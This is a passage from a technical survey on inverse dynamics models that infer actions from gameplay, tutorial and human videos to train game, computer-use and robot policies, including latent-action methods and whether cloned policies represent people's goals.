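Choi and colleagues trained five versions of the labeller with different values of τ and tested them on six of the games to find out how much of the future the labeller needs to see. A mouse correlation of 1 means the predicted movements rise and fall in proportion to the true ones, and 0 means no linear relationship.

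| Future available | Correlation, horizontal | Correlation, vertical | Keyboard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.05 | 39% |
| 50 ms | 0.80 | 0.73 | 49% |
| 100 ms | 0.80 | 0.78 | 73% |
| 150 ms | 0.89 | 0.82 | 77% |
| 200 ms | 0.89 | 0.84 | 74% |

With no future frames, the model is a policy. It has the same network and training data as the other four models, so this comparison isolates the effect of future frames better than VPT's did. One future frame is enough to show which way the view turned. Identifying key presses takes more frames, perhaps because a character takes a moment to speed up or begin a movement.

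The correlation of 0.11 probably understates how predictable hand movements are. A hand moving left usually keeps moving left for the next twentieth of a second. But in this test the model received its own earlier predictions instead of the true movements, so it had little information to help it correct its mistakes.

The keyboard figures are much stricter than VPT's 90.6%. Choi and colleagues divide time into slots of 50 milliseconds and score only the slots where the player pressed or released a key, or the model predicted that they did. The model gets no credit for correctly predicting nothing, and a press that it places one slot late counts as two mistakes. (The scores for mouse buttons are less informative, since they average 96% even with no future frames.)

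### Familiar and unfamiliar games

On the six familiar games, the Generalist-IDM did better than specialist models that Choi and colleagues trained on one game each. Its keyboard accuracy was higher in every game, by less than one point in *Core Keeper*, by 58 points in *Brotato*, and by 5 to 12 points in the rest. Its average horizontal mouse correlation was 0.80, compared with 0.58 for the specialists.

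However, the team had only 6 to 26 hours of recordings for each of these games, while the Generalist-IDM could learn from all 20 games. The result suggests that recordings of other games help when a game has few recordings of its own. It doesn't show that a general labeller would beat a specialist trained on 2,000 hours, as VPT's was.

Two further games tested the model on something new. For the shooter *Battlefield 6*, the results were:

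| Labeller | Keyboard accuracy | Mouse correlation (horizontal, vertical) | Scale error (horizontal, vertical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 62.4% | 0.57, 0.62 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Generalist, no example | 47.8% | 0.57, 0.63 | 3.13, 3.56 |
| Generalist, short example | 52.6% | 0.57, 0.63 | 1.07, 1.05 |
| Generalist, fine-tuned | 58.6% | 0.55, 0.63 | 1.06, 1.04 |

The paper's text does not match this table. It gives the Generalist-IDM's keyboard accuracy as 63% and says the model matches or slightly beats the specialist. In the table, no version of the Generalist-IDM reaches 63% keyboard accuracy, and even the fine-tuned one is about four points behind the specialist. The 63% figure may come from the vertical mouse correlation column, where the generalist scored 63.17 and 63.40 on a scale of 100. The generalist does match the specialist on mouse correlation.

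The last column shows the problem with mouse sensitivity. A scale error of 3.13 means the predicted movements were, on average, too large or too small by a factor of about three. Correlation doesn't measure this error, because tripling every predicted movement leaves the correlation unchanged.

Choi and colleagues corrected most of the error without retraining. They began the sequence with a short piece of *Battlefield 6* play that included the true actions, from which the model could infer how far the view turns for a given mouse movement. The example filled 2,048 tokens. Each frame takes 256, so the example can have held only about seven frames, or a third of a second. The model's window is also 2,048 tokens, so the example soon drops out. The right scale presumably persists because the model continues from its own recent labels.

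This correction needs a few logged actions from the same player, and web videos have none. Their labels may therefore have the wrong scale even when the direction is right.

The other new game was *Ogu and the Secret Forest*, a two-dimensional adventure that uses only the keyboard. The Generalist-IDM labelled only 28% of the scored key events correctly. A specialist reached 12%, but it was trained on at most 2.3 hours of recordings.

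### Help for navigation, harm for manipulation

Choi and colleagues next used the Generalist-IDM to label 1,055 hours of YouTube gameplay. The model had trained on all 20 games in these videos, so its weaker performance in new games didn't affect the labels.

They then tested whether training on this game play could prepare a model to control robots. They trained one copy of InternVL3-1B on the 259 recorded hours, and another on the YouTube videos first and then the same recordings. They then trained both copies, and a third with no game-play training, on robot demonstrations. The table shows the three copies' success rates in two simulated benchmarks, CANVAS for navigation and LIBERO for manipulation with a robot arm.

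| Benchmark | No game play | Recordings only | Pseudo-labels, then recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANVAS | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| LIBERO | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |

The 96.6% and 83.3% figures in the paper's summary come from different models, although the summary presents them together as if one model had achieved both. The model with pseudo-labels was better at navigation and worse at manipulation.

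Choi and colleagues suggest that manipulation needs precise human supervision, while navigation depends more on high-level planning and so benefits from a larger and more varied set of gameplay. Errors in mouse scale would fit this explanation, since they distort the size of a movement but not its direction.

Other results fit this explanation less well. The drop on LIBERO was about six points each for unfamiliar layouts and long tasks, but only 0.2 points when the objects changed, although picking up different objects presumably requires precision too. The pseudo-labels also caused almost no drop on Meta-World, another simulated manipulation benchmark, or on a real arm that had to put a blue cube in a white box. However, the real-arm test had only 30 attempts per model, too few to detect a drop of four points.

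The gain in navigation is also less certain than the loss in manipulation. It is 12 more successes in 150 attempts, half of them in a single simulated orchard, and chance would produce a difference that large nearly one time in ten. LIBERO had 2,000 attempts, so chance variation between attempts can't explain the drop there, although another training run might give a different result.

Both comparisons change the footage as well as the labels. The YouTube videos had lower resolution than the recordings and showed different players. As with FDM-1, a cleaner test would keep the footage the same and change only the labels. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite effects on the two kinds of task need further investigation.

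### Finding the action, then its details

Games rarely require players to type sentences or click small menu items, but office software does. Knowing that someone clicked or typed is of little use to a computer-use policy without knowing where they clicked or what they typed.

*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits the job between two models, both fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first receives ten-second clips at four frames a second and lists the actions with their start and end times, such as a click from 1.5 to 2.0 seconds. The second receives each of these segments separately and fills in where the person clicked or what they typed. It gets at most about 20 frames per segment, so it can process a half-second click at 30 frames a second but a five-second stretch of typing at only four.

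The training data came from OpenCUA, an earlier project that recorded people's screens along with their mouse and keyboard events. The first model trained on 154 hours of recordings and the second on 512,000 short clips.

| Action | Share of real actions found | Share of detections that were real | Share with correct details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll | 80% | 93% | 74% |
| Click | 76% | 88% | 71% |
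| Type text | 64% | 89% | 67% |
| Drag | 52% | 78% | 37% |
| Press a key | 8% | 40% | 36% |
| All | 70% | 88% | 66% |

The first two columns come from 23 hours of held-out recordings. A detection counts as correct if it has the right type and overlaps the real action at all, so these columns don't measure the "millisecond-precision" timing that the paper claims. For the last column, reviewers judged whether each of 500 predicted actions on YouTube tutorials would plausibly have produced the change on screen.

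If the two models' errors are independent, fewer than half of the actions in a tutorial end up in the training data with the right details (70% of 66% is 46%). Almost no single key presses end up there. Pressing Enter may change the whole screen, but the press itself isn't visible the way a moving cursor is, and the first model sees only four frames a second.

Lu and colleagues applied the two models to 39,000 tutorials and obtained 1.52 million steps. GPT-5 then added a short explanation to each step, based on the action, the frames before and after it, and the narration.

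### An action from two screens

The labeller in *Watch and Learn* takes two consecutive screens and predicts the one action between them, without looking for start and end times. The action is a click, release, scroll, cursor movement, wait or piece of typing. For actions with a position, the labeller chooses one of 1,000 columns and one of 1,000 rows. A small text decoder writes out whatever the person typed. A drag is labelled as a click, then a move, then a release.

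Its training data came from the browsing program described earlier, which ran for three and a half days and logged about 600,000 transitions. The designers then discarded actions, other than waits, that had changed fewer than 50 pixels. In the remaining data, an unchanged page almost always follows a wait, so the labeller should choose "wait" when a page doesn't change, even though the program clicked far more often than it waited.

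On held-out transitions, the labeller got both the action and its details right 91.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google. The labeller was least accurate on typing, at 86%.

These held-out transitions came from the same browsing program as the training data. It typed words from a list of about 5,000 common ones and always scrolled by the same distance. The tutorials show people typing formulas and file names in desktop software, so 91.7% is probably too high for them. VideoAgentTrek's 66% comes from real tutorials, so we can't tell from the two figures which labeller is better.

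The six actions also exclude keyboard shortcuts. The designers point out that most shortcuts have a menu equivalent, which a policy can use instead. But when the person in a video presses Ctrl+Z, the labeller has to choose one of the six actions, and none of them is right. The p(doom) labeller avoids this problem by writing shortcuts out as text.

*Watch and Learn* labelled 53,125 tutorials covering 69 programs and turned each into one trajectory, a sequence of screens and actions.

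### Do the labels make better computer users?

Both projects tested their policies on OSWorld-Verified, a set of 369 tasks on a working Ubuntu desktop. *Watch and Learn* also used WindowsAgentArena, a similar test for Windows. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each policy completed.

| Labels from | Policy trained | Test | Without the videos | With the videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAgentTrek | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | OSWorld-Verified | 9.3% | 15.8% |
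| *Watch and Learn* | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | OSWorld-Verified | 1.9% | 13.0% |
| *Watch and Learn* | UI-TARS-1.5 7B | OSWorld-Verified | 27.3% | 31.1% |
| *Watch and Learn* | UI-TARS-1.5 7B | WindowsAgentArena | 18.1% | 24.0% |

The first two rows use the same model but different baselines. Lu and colleagues' baseline had already trained on human demonstrations, which raised its score from 4.5% to 9.3%. The Qwen baseline in *Watch and Learn* had no such training, so the larger gain there includes learning the basics of computer use.

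VideoAgentTrek's gain may not all come from its action labels. The policy that used videos was trained on 26 billion more tokens than its baseline, including GPT-5's explanations and some separate examples of locating items on a screen. It scored 13.3% with half of the video data, so the amount of video does seem to matter.

*Watch and Learn* has a better control. It also labelled the same videos with TongUI, which prompts an existing computer-use model to name the actions. With TongUI's labels, Qwen reached only 5.4% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 13.0% with the paper's own labels. UI-TARS fell from 27.3% without the videos to 23.8% on OSWorld-Verified, and from 18.1% to 12.9% on WindowsAgentArena. Since the videos were the same, the difference has to come from the labels, and training on poorly labelled videos can evidently be worse than not using the videos at all.

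The designers also tried giving existing models relevant tutorials as examples in the prompt, without training them. OpenAI's o3 scored 21.8% both with no examples and with the video frames alone. Adding the inferred actions raised the score to 23.0%, and adding written reasoning raised it to 24.3%. The actions therefore contributed something the frames did not, but the 1.2-point gain amounts to only about four tasks.

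Most of the improvement was in the Chrome browser, the image editor GIMP and the video player VLC, which have plenty of step-by-step tutorials. The gains were smaller in programs that need a lot of typing, such as the code editor VS Code.

### Reading the buttons off the screen

Some videos show the player's inputs, so the inputs don't have to be inferred. Speedrunners, who compete to finish games quickly, often display a small picture of a controller in a corner of the screen, with each button lighting up as they press it. Other players now do this too. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of these videos, covering more than 1,000 games.

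Their software finds the controller by comparing 25 frames from each video with about 300 templates of common designs. A second model takes the cropped picture, classifies each button as pressed or not, and places each joystick on an 11 × 11 grid. To train this model, the team pasted controllers with random button presses and joystick positions onto game frames. This produced 8 million examples with exact labels, without anyone having to record play.

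The team kept only stretches in which the player acted in at least half of the time steps, which left 40,000 hours. They did this because a policy trained on all the data predicted too many null actions, as VPT's first policies had. They also covered the controller in every frame so that a policy couldn't learn to copy the lit buttons instead of playing the game.

Reading a label avoids several problems with inferring one. A press that has no effect in the game still lights up the button. If two buttons do the same thing, the picture shows which one the player used, so the labels don't depend on other people's habits. The same reader works for any game because it doesn't need to learn what the buttons do.

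The labels still contain errors. On recordings of six games with logged inputs, the reader reached an R² of 0.84 for joystick positions and 96% accuracy for buttons. Unpressed buttons may inflate the button accuracy, as they may have inflated VPT's. The controller picture can also lag slightly behind the game. Players can reassign their buttons, so a correctly labelled press may not trigger that button's usual action.

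Magne and colleagues trained a policy on the 40,000 hours by behavioural cloning. To test it on an unfamiliar game, they left one game out of the training data, then fine-tuned the policy on limited play from that game. Its completion rate was on average 10% higher, in relative terms, than that of the same network trained from scratch on the same play. With 30 hours of play, the advantage reached 52% for one kind of task.

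Only a small fraction of gameplay videos show a controller, and the method can't label the rest. But the videos that do show one could help researchers check an IDM on web footage, because the visible controller approximately records the player's inputs. Researchers would have to cover the controller first, or the IDM could get the inputs from it instead of from the gameplay.

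## What happens when the person filmed has a different body from the machine?

Players in gameplay videos pressed keys that a policy can also press. When someone is filmed chopping an onion, no robot commands produce the motion, so there are none to recover. The cook's muscles move a human hand, while a robot needs a setting for each motor in a differently shaped arm and hand. Researchers call this difference between the body filmed and the machine being trained the embodiment gap.

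*Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap between human and robot into two parts. The visual gap is that the video shows a human arm, while the robot's camera will show a robot arm. The action gap is that no exact rule converts a human hand's pose into robot joint commands, because the two hands bend in different places. Even a perfect conversion would give the shape of the grasp but not how firmly to grip.

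An IDM trained on robot recordings learns to infer which command caused the change between two pictures of a robot. No robot command caused the change between two pictures of a human hand, but the model still outputs joint angles, and nothing in its training determines what they should be.

The evidence for this failure is mostly indirect. Lee and colleagues compared human and robot footage using the image features their policy relies on. Raw human video scored 125.5 against real robot video, on a measure where identical collections score zero. This score measures how unfamiliar the footage is, not how wrong the labels would be. They also give an example of what an IDM does outside its training data. Their robots' necks and bases never moved in the recordings, so the IDM always labels them as still, even if the camera is moving.

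### Redrawing the person as a robot

Retargeting, the usual way to use human video, estimates the pose of the person's hand and converts it to the nearest robot pose. RoboTryOn, a system by Lee and colleagues, instead redraws the video first and then infers the actions. It is named after virtual try-on software, which shows a shopper in different clothes.

1. The software picks out keyframes, moments when both wrists slow down and the hands aren't blurred. A video of someone moving one object has about four.
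2. An image model paints a robot arm and hand over the human ones in each keyframe. A 17-point skeleton of the human hand gives the rough pose, and the previous redrawn keyframe shows what the robot looks like.
3. A video model fills in the frames between keyframes, following the motion of the skeleton.
4. The IDM takes pairs of frames one second apart and infers the 20 joint commands between them.
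5. A final calculation corrects the position of the wrist.

The image model trains on robot video with the arm hidden, and it learns to paint the arm back in from the skeleton. It never trains on matching films of a person and a robot. The hidden area is larger and smoother than the arm, so its outline doesn't show what was underneath. A human video with the arm hidden therefore looks much the same, and the model paints a robot arm into it.

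The IDM trained on about nine hours of teleoperation, in which people remotely controlled three kinds of robot. It located the wrist less accurately than software that reconstructs the human hand from two camera views. The team therefore took the wrist position from that software and used inverse kinematics to calculate the arm joint angles that would put the robot's hand there. They kept the IDM's commands for the fingers.

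To check these labels, the researchers replayed them in simulated copies of the filmed scenes. The robot completed the task with them in 69.7% of 66 episodes, compared with 34.8% for retargeted actions. Retargeting usually brought the hand close to the object, but the hand often failed to grip it.

The main experiments used two real robots, OpenArm and RB-Y1, each with two arms. For four pick-and-place tasks, the team had 50 teleoperated demonstrations per robot and 50 human videos. They had only 50 human videos for each of seven other tasks, which included pouring, brushing, putting a bottle on a shelf, and three tasks that need both hands.

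One experiment compared RoboTryOn with two retargeting methods. EgoMimic hides the human arm, and Masquerade covers it with a computer-drawn robot. Both also have to edit the camera picture while the robot is working. The table shows success rates over 28 trials per task.

| Training data | OpenArm, four demonstrated tasks | OpenArm, seven new tasks | RB-Y1, four demonstrated tasks | RB-Y1, seven new tasks |
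|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation only | 47.3% | 3.1% | 69.6% | 1.0% |
| With EgoMimic | 50.0% | 5.1% | 63.4% | 5.1% |
| With Masquerade | 67.9% | 8.2% | 63.4% | 7.7% |
| With RoboTryOn | 75.9% | 73.0% | 79.5% | 46.9% |
| RoboTryOn videos only | 57.1% | 48.5% | 60.7% | 40.3% |

RoboTryOn's image model, video model and IDM trained on about 250 more OpenArm recordings and 150 more RB-Y1 recordings than the policies did, and the two rival methods didn't use these extra recordings. But the recordings didn't show the seven new tasks, so they are unlikely to explain a gap of 40 to 65 points.

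The wrist correction mattered most on the new tasks, where removing it lowered OpenArm's success rate from 73.0% to 48.0%. On the demonstrated tasks, the rate fell from 75.9% to 65.2%. Lee and colleagues point out that many movements in the new tasks were outside the IDM's training data. An IDM can therefore label unfamiliar tasks, but its errors grow as the movements become less familiar.

People also move faster than teleoperated robots, about 25% faster in this study, and the policies copied that speed. When the team slowed the redrawn videos to the robots' usual speed, OpenArm's success rate on the demonstrated tasks rose to 85.7%, while its success rate on the new tasks changed little.

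Recording a human video took about a fifth as long as recording a teleoperated demonstration. Redrawing 15 seconds of video took nearly 12 minutes on one H100 GPU, and the IDM accounted for 22 seconds of that time.

However, the team filmed these videos with a fixed camera placed where the robot's head camera would be, rather than taking them from the internet. Neither the video model nor the IDM had trained on footage like most cooking videos, where the camera is somewhere else or moves with the cook's head. The labels also contain no forces, so the method isn't yet accurate enough for tasks such as pushing a plug into a tight socket.

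### Generating the robot video instead

*DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses generated video of the robot instead of film of a person, so the IDM doesn't have to deal with human hands. It fine-tunes a video generator, already trained on internet video, on recordings of the robot. Given a photograph of a scene and an instruction such as "pour water", the generator produces a video of the robot carrying out the instruction. The IDM labels the actions in the video, and a policy trains on the result.

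The generator can also depict actions that the robot's recordings never showed, presumably because it was first trained on internet video. For the GR1 humanoid robot, the team had 2,884 teleoperated recordings, all of the robot picking up objects and putting them down. They generated 50 videos for each of 14 new behaviours and trained a policy only on those videos. That policy scored 43.2% on average, compared with 11.2% for a policy trained on the real recordings. On 13 tasks in unfamiliar rooms, the policy trained on generated videos averaged 28.5% and the one trained on real recordings averaged zero.

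These scores include partial credit. In the pouring task, for example, picking up the bottle earned half a point, which is why a policy that had never poured anything scored 40%. Results for the new behaviours ranged from 95% for watering flowers to 10% for closing a lunchbox.

The IDM supplies the joint commands, without which a robot couldn't execute the video. It trained on the same pick-and-place recordings as the generator, then labelled pouring and ironing without a logged example of either. As in Minecraft, it only had to learn what the commands do. Jang and colleagues gave it only two frames, leaving out the instruction and the robot's joint readings, so that it would learn nothing except the robot's dynamics. (Some earlier systems ran the generator and IDM live on the robot, which in the ideal case gives the same policy as labelling.)

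Each generated video was much less useful for training than a real demonstration. On a simulated set of 24 kitchen tasks, a policy trained on 240,000 generated videos alone succeeded 20.6% of the time. Policies trained on real demonstrations succeeded 17.4% of the time with 30 demonstrations per task and 32.1% with 100 per task. The 240,000 videos therefore helped less than 2,400 real demonstrations. Generating them took 54 hours on 1,500 GPUs. Adding generated videos to 300 real demonstrations per task still raised the success rate from 49.6% to 57.6%.

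### Screening out impossible videos

Video generators can produce physically impossible events, such as a hand passing through a cup. An IDM may label the hand's movement correctly and still produce a useless demonstration.

Jang and colleagues mainly tested for this by scoring whole generators. They used vision-language models to rate whether the robot in each test video completed the instruction and whether its motion looked physically plausible. Generators with higher scores tended to produce better policies. The team also replayed the IDM's labels in a simulated copy of GR1 and found that most failures came from the video rather than the labels.

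Later projects reject individual videos. In *VeriTouch*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generate video together with readings from touch sensors on the gripper. A model fine-tuned on about 900 human-rated videos scores each new video for plausibility and how well it follows the instruction. Further checks reject a video if the touch readings look unlike real ones, if the force is wrong for the task, or if the gripper appears to touch the object at a different time than the sensors register contact. Only videos that pass go to the IDM.

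Across four policies and five real tasks, the average success rate was 19.4% with real demonstrations alone, 22.9% with an equal number of unscreened videos added, and 33.8% with screened videos. The first increase is small enough to be chance, so nearly all the benefit may depend on the screening. *Robotic Manipulation by Imitating Generated Videos Without Physical Demonstrations* (2025) also reports large gains from discarding failed videos, including a rise from 20% to 70% on a sweeping task.

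An IDM can also help improve the generator. *EVA* (2026) infers actions from generated videos and trains the generator with a reward based on those actions. This made the robot's arm look more plausible, with less bending and stretching, but only slightly improved object behaviour. The reward depends on the robot's inferred motion, so it contains little information about whether a cup should have tipped over.

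### Learning codes before commands

RoboTryOn and DreamGen both need hours of robot recordings before they can label anything. Methods that use latent actions learn mostly from unlabelled video and need real commands only at the end.

LAPO, an algorithm by Schmidt and Jiang, does this in three stages. Let s be one state and s' the next.

    stage 1 (no labels):   minimise  ‖ s' - f(s, h(s, s')) ‖²
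    stage 2 (no labels):   minimise  ‖ h(s, s') - g(s) ‖²
    stage 3 (labels):      fit  φ(a | g(s))

In stage 1, a latent IDM, h, turns each pair of states into a code. A forward model, f, then predicts the second state from the first state and the code. If the code could hold enough information, h might copy the second state into it. LAPO discourages this by rounding each code to the nearest entry in a limited list, so the code has to describe the change more briefly.

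In stage 2, a latent policy, g, learns to predict the code from the first state alone. In stage 3, a small decoder, φ, learns from the labelled recordings to convert the latent policy's output into real actions.

In the maze from the beginning, stage 1 could find four codes, one for each direction. The video would not show which key belongs to which code, but one labelled move in each direction would be enough to match them.

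Morin and colleagues changed the order of the last two stages to make LAPO+:

    stage 2 (labels):      fit  φ(a | h(s, s'))
    stage 3 (no labels):   clone actions drawn from  φ(a | h(s, s'))

LAPO+ decodes the latent IDM instead of the latent policy. This gives an ordinary IDM that outputs real actions and then labels all the video for behavioural cloning. As with VPT, the aim is to use fewer labels, since decoding a policy is a form of cloning.

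The original order can lose information because codes are averaged before they are decoded. Suppose the codes for moving left, standing still and moving right are -1, 0 and +1. At a fork where half of the players go each way, the latent policy minimises its squared error by predicting the average, 0. The decoder then can't distinguish the fork from a place where everyone stands still. LAPO+ decodes each move separately, before any averaging. Real codes contain many numbers, so exact overlaps like this should be rare, but averaging can still make decoding harder.

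In the Procgen comparison with few labels, LAPO and LAPO+ often scored far higher than ordinary IDM labelling and cloning, and LAPO+ consistently beat LAPO. LAPO and LAPO+ tended to fall behind when there were many labels.

Morin and colleagues mention possible trade-offs but don't identify the cause. One likely reason is that the latent IDM stays fixed after stage 1, and the labels train only the decoder. If the latent IDM gave two actions the same code, more labels can't separate them, whereas an ordinary IDM can keep learning the difference.

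### When the background moves

Stage 1 trains the code to predict the next picture, whatever caused the change. In a film of someone cooking, a finger closing on a knife might change 50 pixels, while a person walking past changes 1,000. Because the code has limited space, it reduces the error more by describing the passer-by than by describing the finger.

In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025), Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues tested this with four simulated bodies, including a humanoid and a one-legged hopper. They played videos behind each body, shook the camera and changed the body's colour. With these distractions, LAPO did worse than both ordinary IDM labelling and behaviour cloning from the few available labels.

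Limiting the size of the code can make the problem worse, because background motion takes up space needed to encode actions. Nikulin and colleagues removed the rounding and enlarged the codes from 128 numbers to 8,192. Together with other changes, this made the true actions eight times easier to recover from the codes, by their measure. But the larger codes also encoded the background, and the resulting policies were only slightly better than plain cloning.

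Using the labels earlier, in stage 1, helped much more. The team had labels for 128 of 5,000 recordings, about 2.5%, and required the codes to predict those actions. On average, the resulting policies performed 44% as well as cloning with every action labelled, and they beat ordinary IDM labelling for all four bodies. An ordinary IDM learned to ignore backgrounds like those in its labelled recordings but generalised less well to new ones.

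The same group then trained the codes on three of the bodies and used labels from the fourth. Even with labels in stage 1, the result was no better than cloning from the fourth body's labels alone. Of their tests, this one is most like learning from people and then controlling a robot, though a human hand and a robot hand probably have more in common than a humanoid and a hopper.

Codes learned from real human video can fail in a similar way. In *ConLA*, Dai, Lan and colleagues (2026) took a code from one pair of frames and applied it to the first frame of another pair. If the code described only the movement, the forward model should have repeated that movement in the new scene. It did not, because the code had stored the appearance of the second frame in the original pair.

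To fix this, Dai and colleagues split each code in half. Playing two frames backwards reverses the movement but leaves the scene looking the same, so they train one half to stay constant when the order is reversed, which makes it capture appearance. They train the other half to be similar across clips of the same kind of action, such as picking or placing, and use only this half as the latent action. They call the method unsupervised, although it needs an action category for every clip.

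They trained the codes and a policy on human video, then fine-tuned the policy on a small set of robot recordings to convert its codes into commands. In a simulated test, the policy's success rate was 12.5% higher than that of LAPA, an earlier latent-action method for robots, and 1.1% higher than that of a policy pretrained on real robot recordings. The 1.1% margin is too small to show that human video is better, but it suggests that human video can be about as useful as robot recordings for pretraining when the codes describe movement.

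## Do the labels reveal what people want, or only what they do?

An IDM can label every key press in a video correctly without revealing why the person pressed those keys. Suppose OpenAI asks a contractor to collect as much wood as possible. Pressing the attack button is an action. Cutting down a tree is a skill, which combines many presses with walking and turning. The contractor's goal, the outcome they want at that moment, is a big pile of wood. Their preferences are whatever makes that goal worth pursuing, and also guide their choices in other situations. This contractor may just want the $20 an hour, while someone who loves building houses could press the same keys in front of the same tree.

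The IDM outputs actions, and VPT showed that a policy can learn skills by cloning enough of them. It is less clear how much the policy learns about people's goals, and even less clear how much it learns about their preferences.

### What a label adds to the video

Let V be a video, G the goal of the person in it, and  the labels that the IDM assigns.

1. The IDM is a fixed model, and V is its only input.
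2. Two people with different goals but identical videos would therefore get labels drawn from the same probabilities: p(Â | V, G) = p(Â | V).
3. By Bayes' rule, someone who already has the video learns nothing more about the goal from the labels: p(G | V, Â) = p(G | V).
4. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Between the goal and the labels, given the video, it is zero: I(G; Â | V) = 0.

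The IDM's weights do contain information from outside the video, but it concerns the controls and the labelled players' habits.

A log of the real key presses can contain more information than the IDM's labels. In the earlier example of the two door keys, a log would show that a player locked the door before dark, which suggests that they wanted to keep monsters out. The IDM's label would be only a guess at which key the player pressed.

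Pseudo-labels add no information to the footage, but they turn it into something a policy can train on. Similarly, a translation of a letter contains nothing that the original lacks, but it helps a reader who doesn't know the language.

The labels also depend on later frames, which the policy never receives. If a player at a fork turns left towards a village, the label "left" can therefore contain information about the player's destination that the earlier frames didn't show. Although this information still comes from the footage, behavioural cloning uses it to train the policy to predict where people are going.

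### A policy that averages over players

Minecraft play usually has a goal behind it, stated or not, as *Optimus-2* (2025), a paper on a Minecraft agent, points out. VPT's policy doesn't receive that goal. If h is the history of frames so far, the best the policy can do is average over the goals that the player might have:

    p(a | h)  =  sum over g of  p(g | h) · p(a | h, g)

Here p(g | h) is the probability of each goal given what the player has done so far, and p(a | h, g) is the probability of each next action given that goal and history. If the demonstrators have different goals, IDM labelling recovers this mixture policy in the ideal case analysed by Morin and colleagues.

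Suppose 60% of the players in a set of videos want to build a house and 40% want to mine. Every minute or so, each player either gathers materials on the surface or goes underground. Builders gather 90% of the time and miners 20%. At the first choice, a well-trained clone gathers with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%. After that, earlier choices give some evidence of the goal.

| Choices so far | Chance that the player is a builder | Chance of gathering next |
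|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 62% |
| Gathered once | 87% | 81% |
| Gathered twice | 97% | 88% |
| Went underground once | 16% | 31% |
| Went underground twice | 2% | 22% |

When the clone plays, its history consists of its own past actions. If it happens to gather first, its history looks like a builder's, so it will probably gather again. It starts without a goal but soon acts as if it had one. Over many sessions, about 60% of its runs resemble a builder's and 40% a miner's.

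If the clone has no memory of its earlier choices, and nothing on the screen reveals them, it has a 62% chance of gathering at every choice. This matches the average across all players, but in ten choices builders gather about nine times and miners about twice. The clone gathers five, six or seven times in two-thirds of its ten-choice sessions, whereas fewer than 6% of players do. It keeps switching between the two projects and may finish neither.

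The attention of VPT's policy covers 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, much less than the time between choices like these. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examined a version with about 250 million parameters that OpenAI had trained further, by reinforcement learning, to make a diamond pickaxe. The network can carry over some information from older frames, but when the researchers inserted a single misleading frame, it changed action probabilities by only around 0.1% after the 6.4 seconds. When they erased the network's memory at every step, the agent barely managed to chop one log and never crafted anything.

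With its normal memory, however, this agent sometimes completes the whole task, which takes it 3 to 10 minutes. Jucys and colleagues suggest that it works out which stage it has reached from what is on the screen. An agent that has a stone pickaxe but no iron one, for example, probably needs iron ore. They also found that it attends mostly to the last three or four frames and to a few key moments, such as a block breaking.

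The game world can therefore partly substitute for a clone's memory. A half-built wall would help a clone continue building. But a pile of wood doesn't show whether the player collected it for a house or for mining tools, so a clone that has forgotten its earlier choices can still change projects at that point.

### Could a good predictor infer goals anyway?

The mixture formula also gives some reason for optimism, because a policy predicts people best when it estimates p(g | h) well. The training loss therefore rewards inferring goals, particularly when a goal affects behaviour for a long time. Baker and colleagues suggest that a network trained to predict human actions would arguably learn the most important information in a scene, and might even be a good starting point for a model that explains what is happening in a video.

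Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for inferred goals in small artificial worlds. In one, a computer-generated expert walked around a 7 × 7 grid and visited coloured squares in a set order. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the expert's next action and the next observation, without giving it the order. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the expert's current subgoal (one of four pairs of colours) from the transformer's internal activations.

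The probes identified the correct subgoal about 30% of the time in the early layers, not much better than guessing, and about 50% of the time from roughly the middle of the network onward. They could not have been right every time, because the expert's first steps often don't show which square it is heading for. As the expert kept moving, the probes gave more probability to the correct subgoal.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the network. To test whether that information could also direct behaviour, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a small linear controller for each subgoal, which altered the activations halfway through the network. When they switched these controllers on in the right order, the network completed longer tasks with a high success rate, even though it had never trained on those sequences of subgoals. They trained the controllers using the true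 subgoals, but in a later experiment, a second network learned similar controllers without being given any subgoals.

These are favourable conditions for inferring goals. The possible goals were a handful of coloured squares, the training data contained the expert's true actions, and the network's input included the whole run so far. The network was also trained to predict observations, which may have helped, whereas VPT's policy trains only on actions. When the researchers gave observation prediction very little weight, some networks failed to learn usable subgoals, although the researchers suspect this was peculiar to their environment.

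Similar evidence exists for a network that learned to solve mazes containing cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's location, and they could redirect the agent by changing a single activation. But this agent learned by reinforcement learning, so it had a reward to pursue, and a clone has none.

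A network can also encode a goal without acting on it. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four robot policies that take written instructions. In a simulated scene with six objects, they changed only the instruction, naming a different object. Depending on the policy, the robot still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13%. Two of the policies behaved similarly on real robots. Yet linear probes could accurately recover the new target from the networks' activations.

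In many robot datasets, each scene appears repeatedly with the same task, so the scene alone is enough to predict the demonstrator's actions. A policy trained on such data can ignore the instruction without increasing its loss. Jiang and colleagues studied goals people stated in words, which should be easier for a network to use than goals it has to infer from movement.

No one appears to have published a comparable study that probes a policy cloned from human video for goals the people filmed never stated. The grid experiments make it plausible that VPT's policy represents some goals, but they can't show that it does. If a probe did find such representations, researchers would still need evidence that they affect what the policy does.

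### The villager under the leaves

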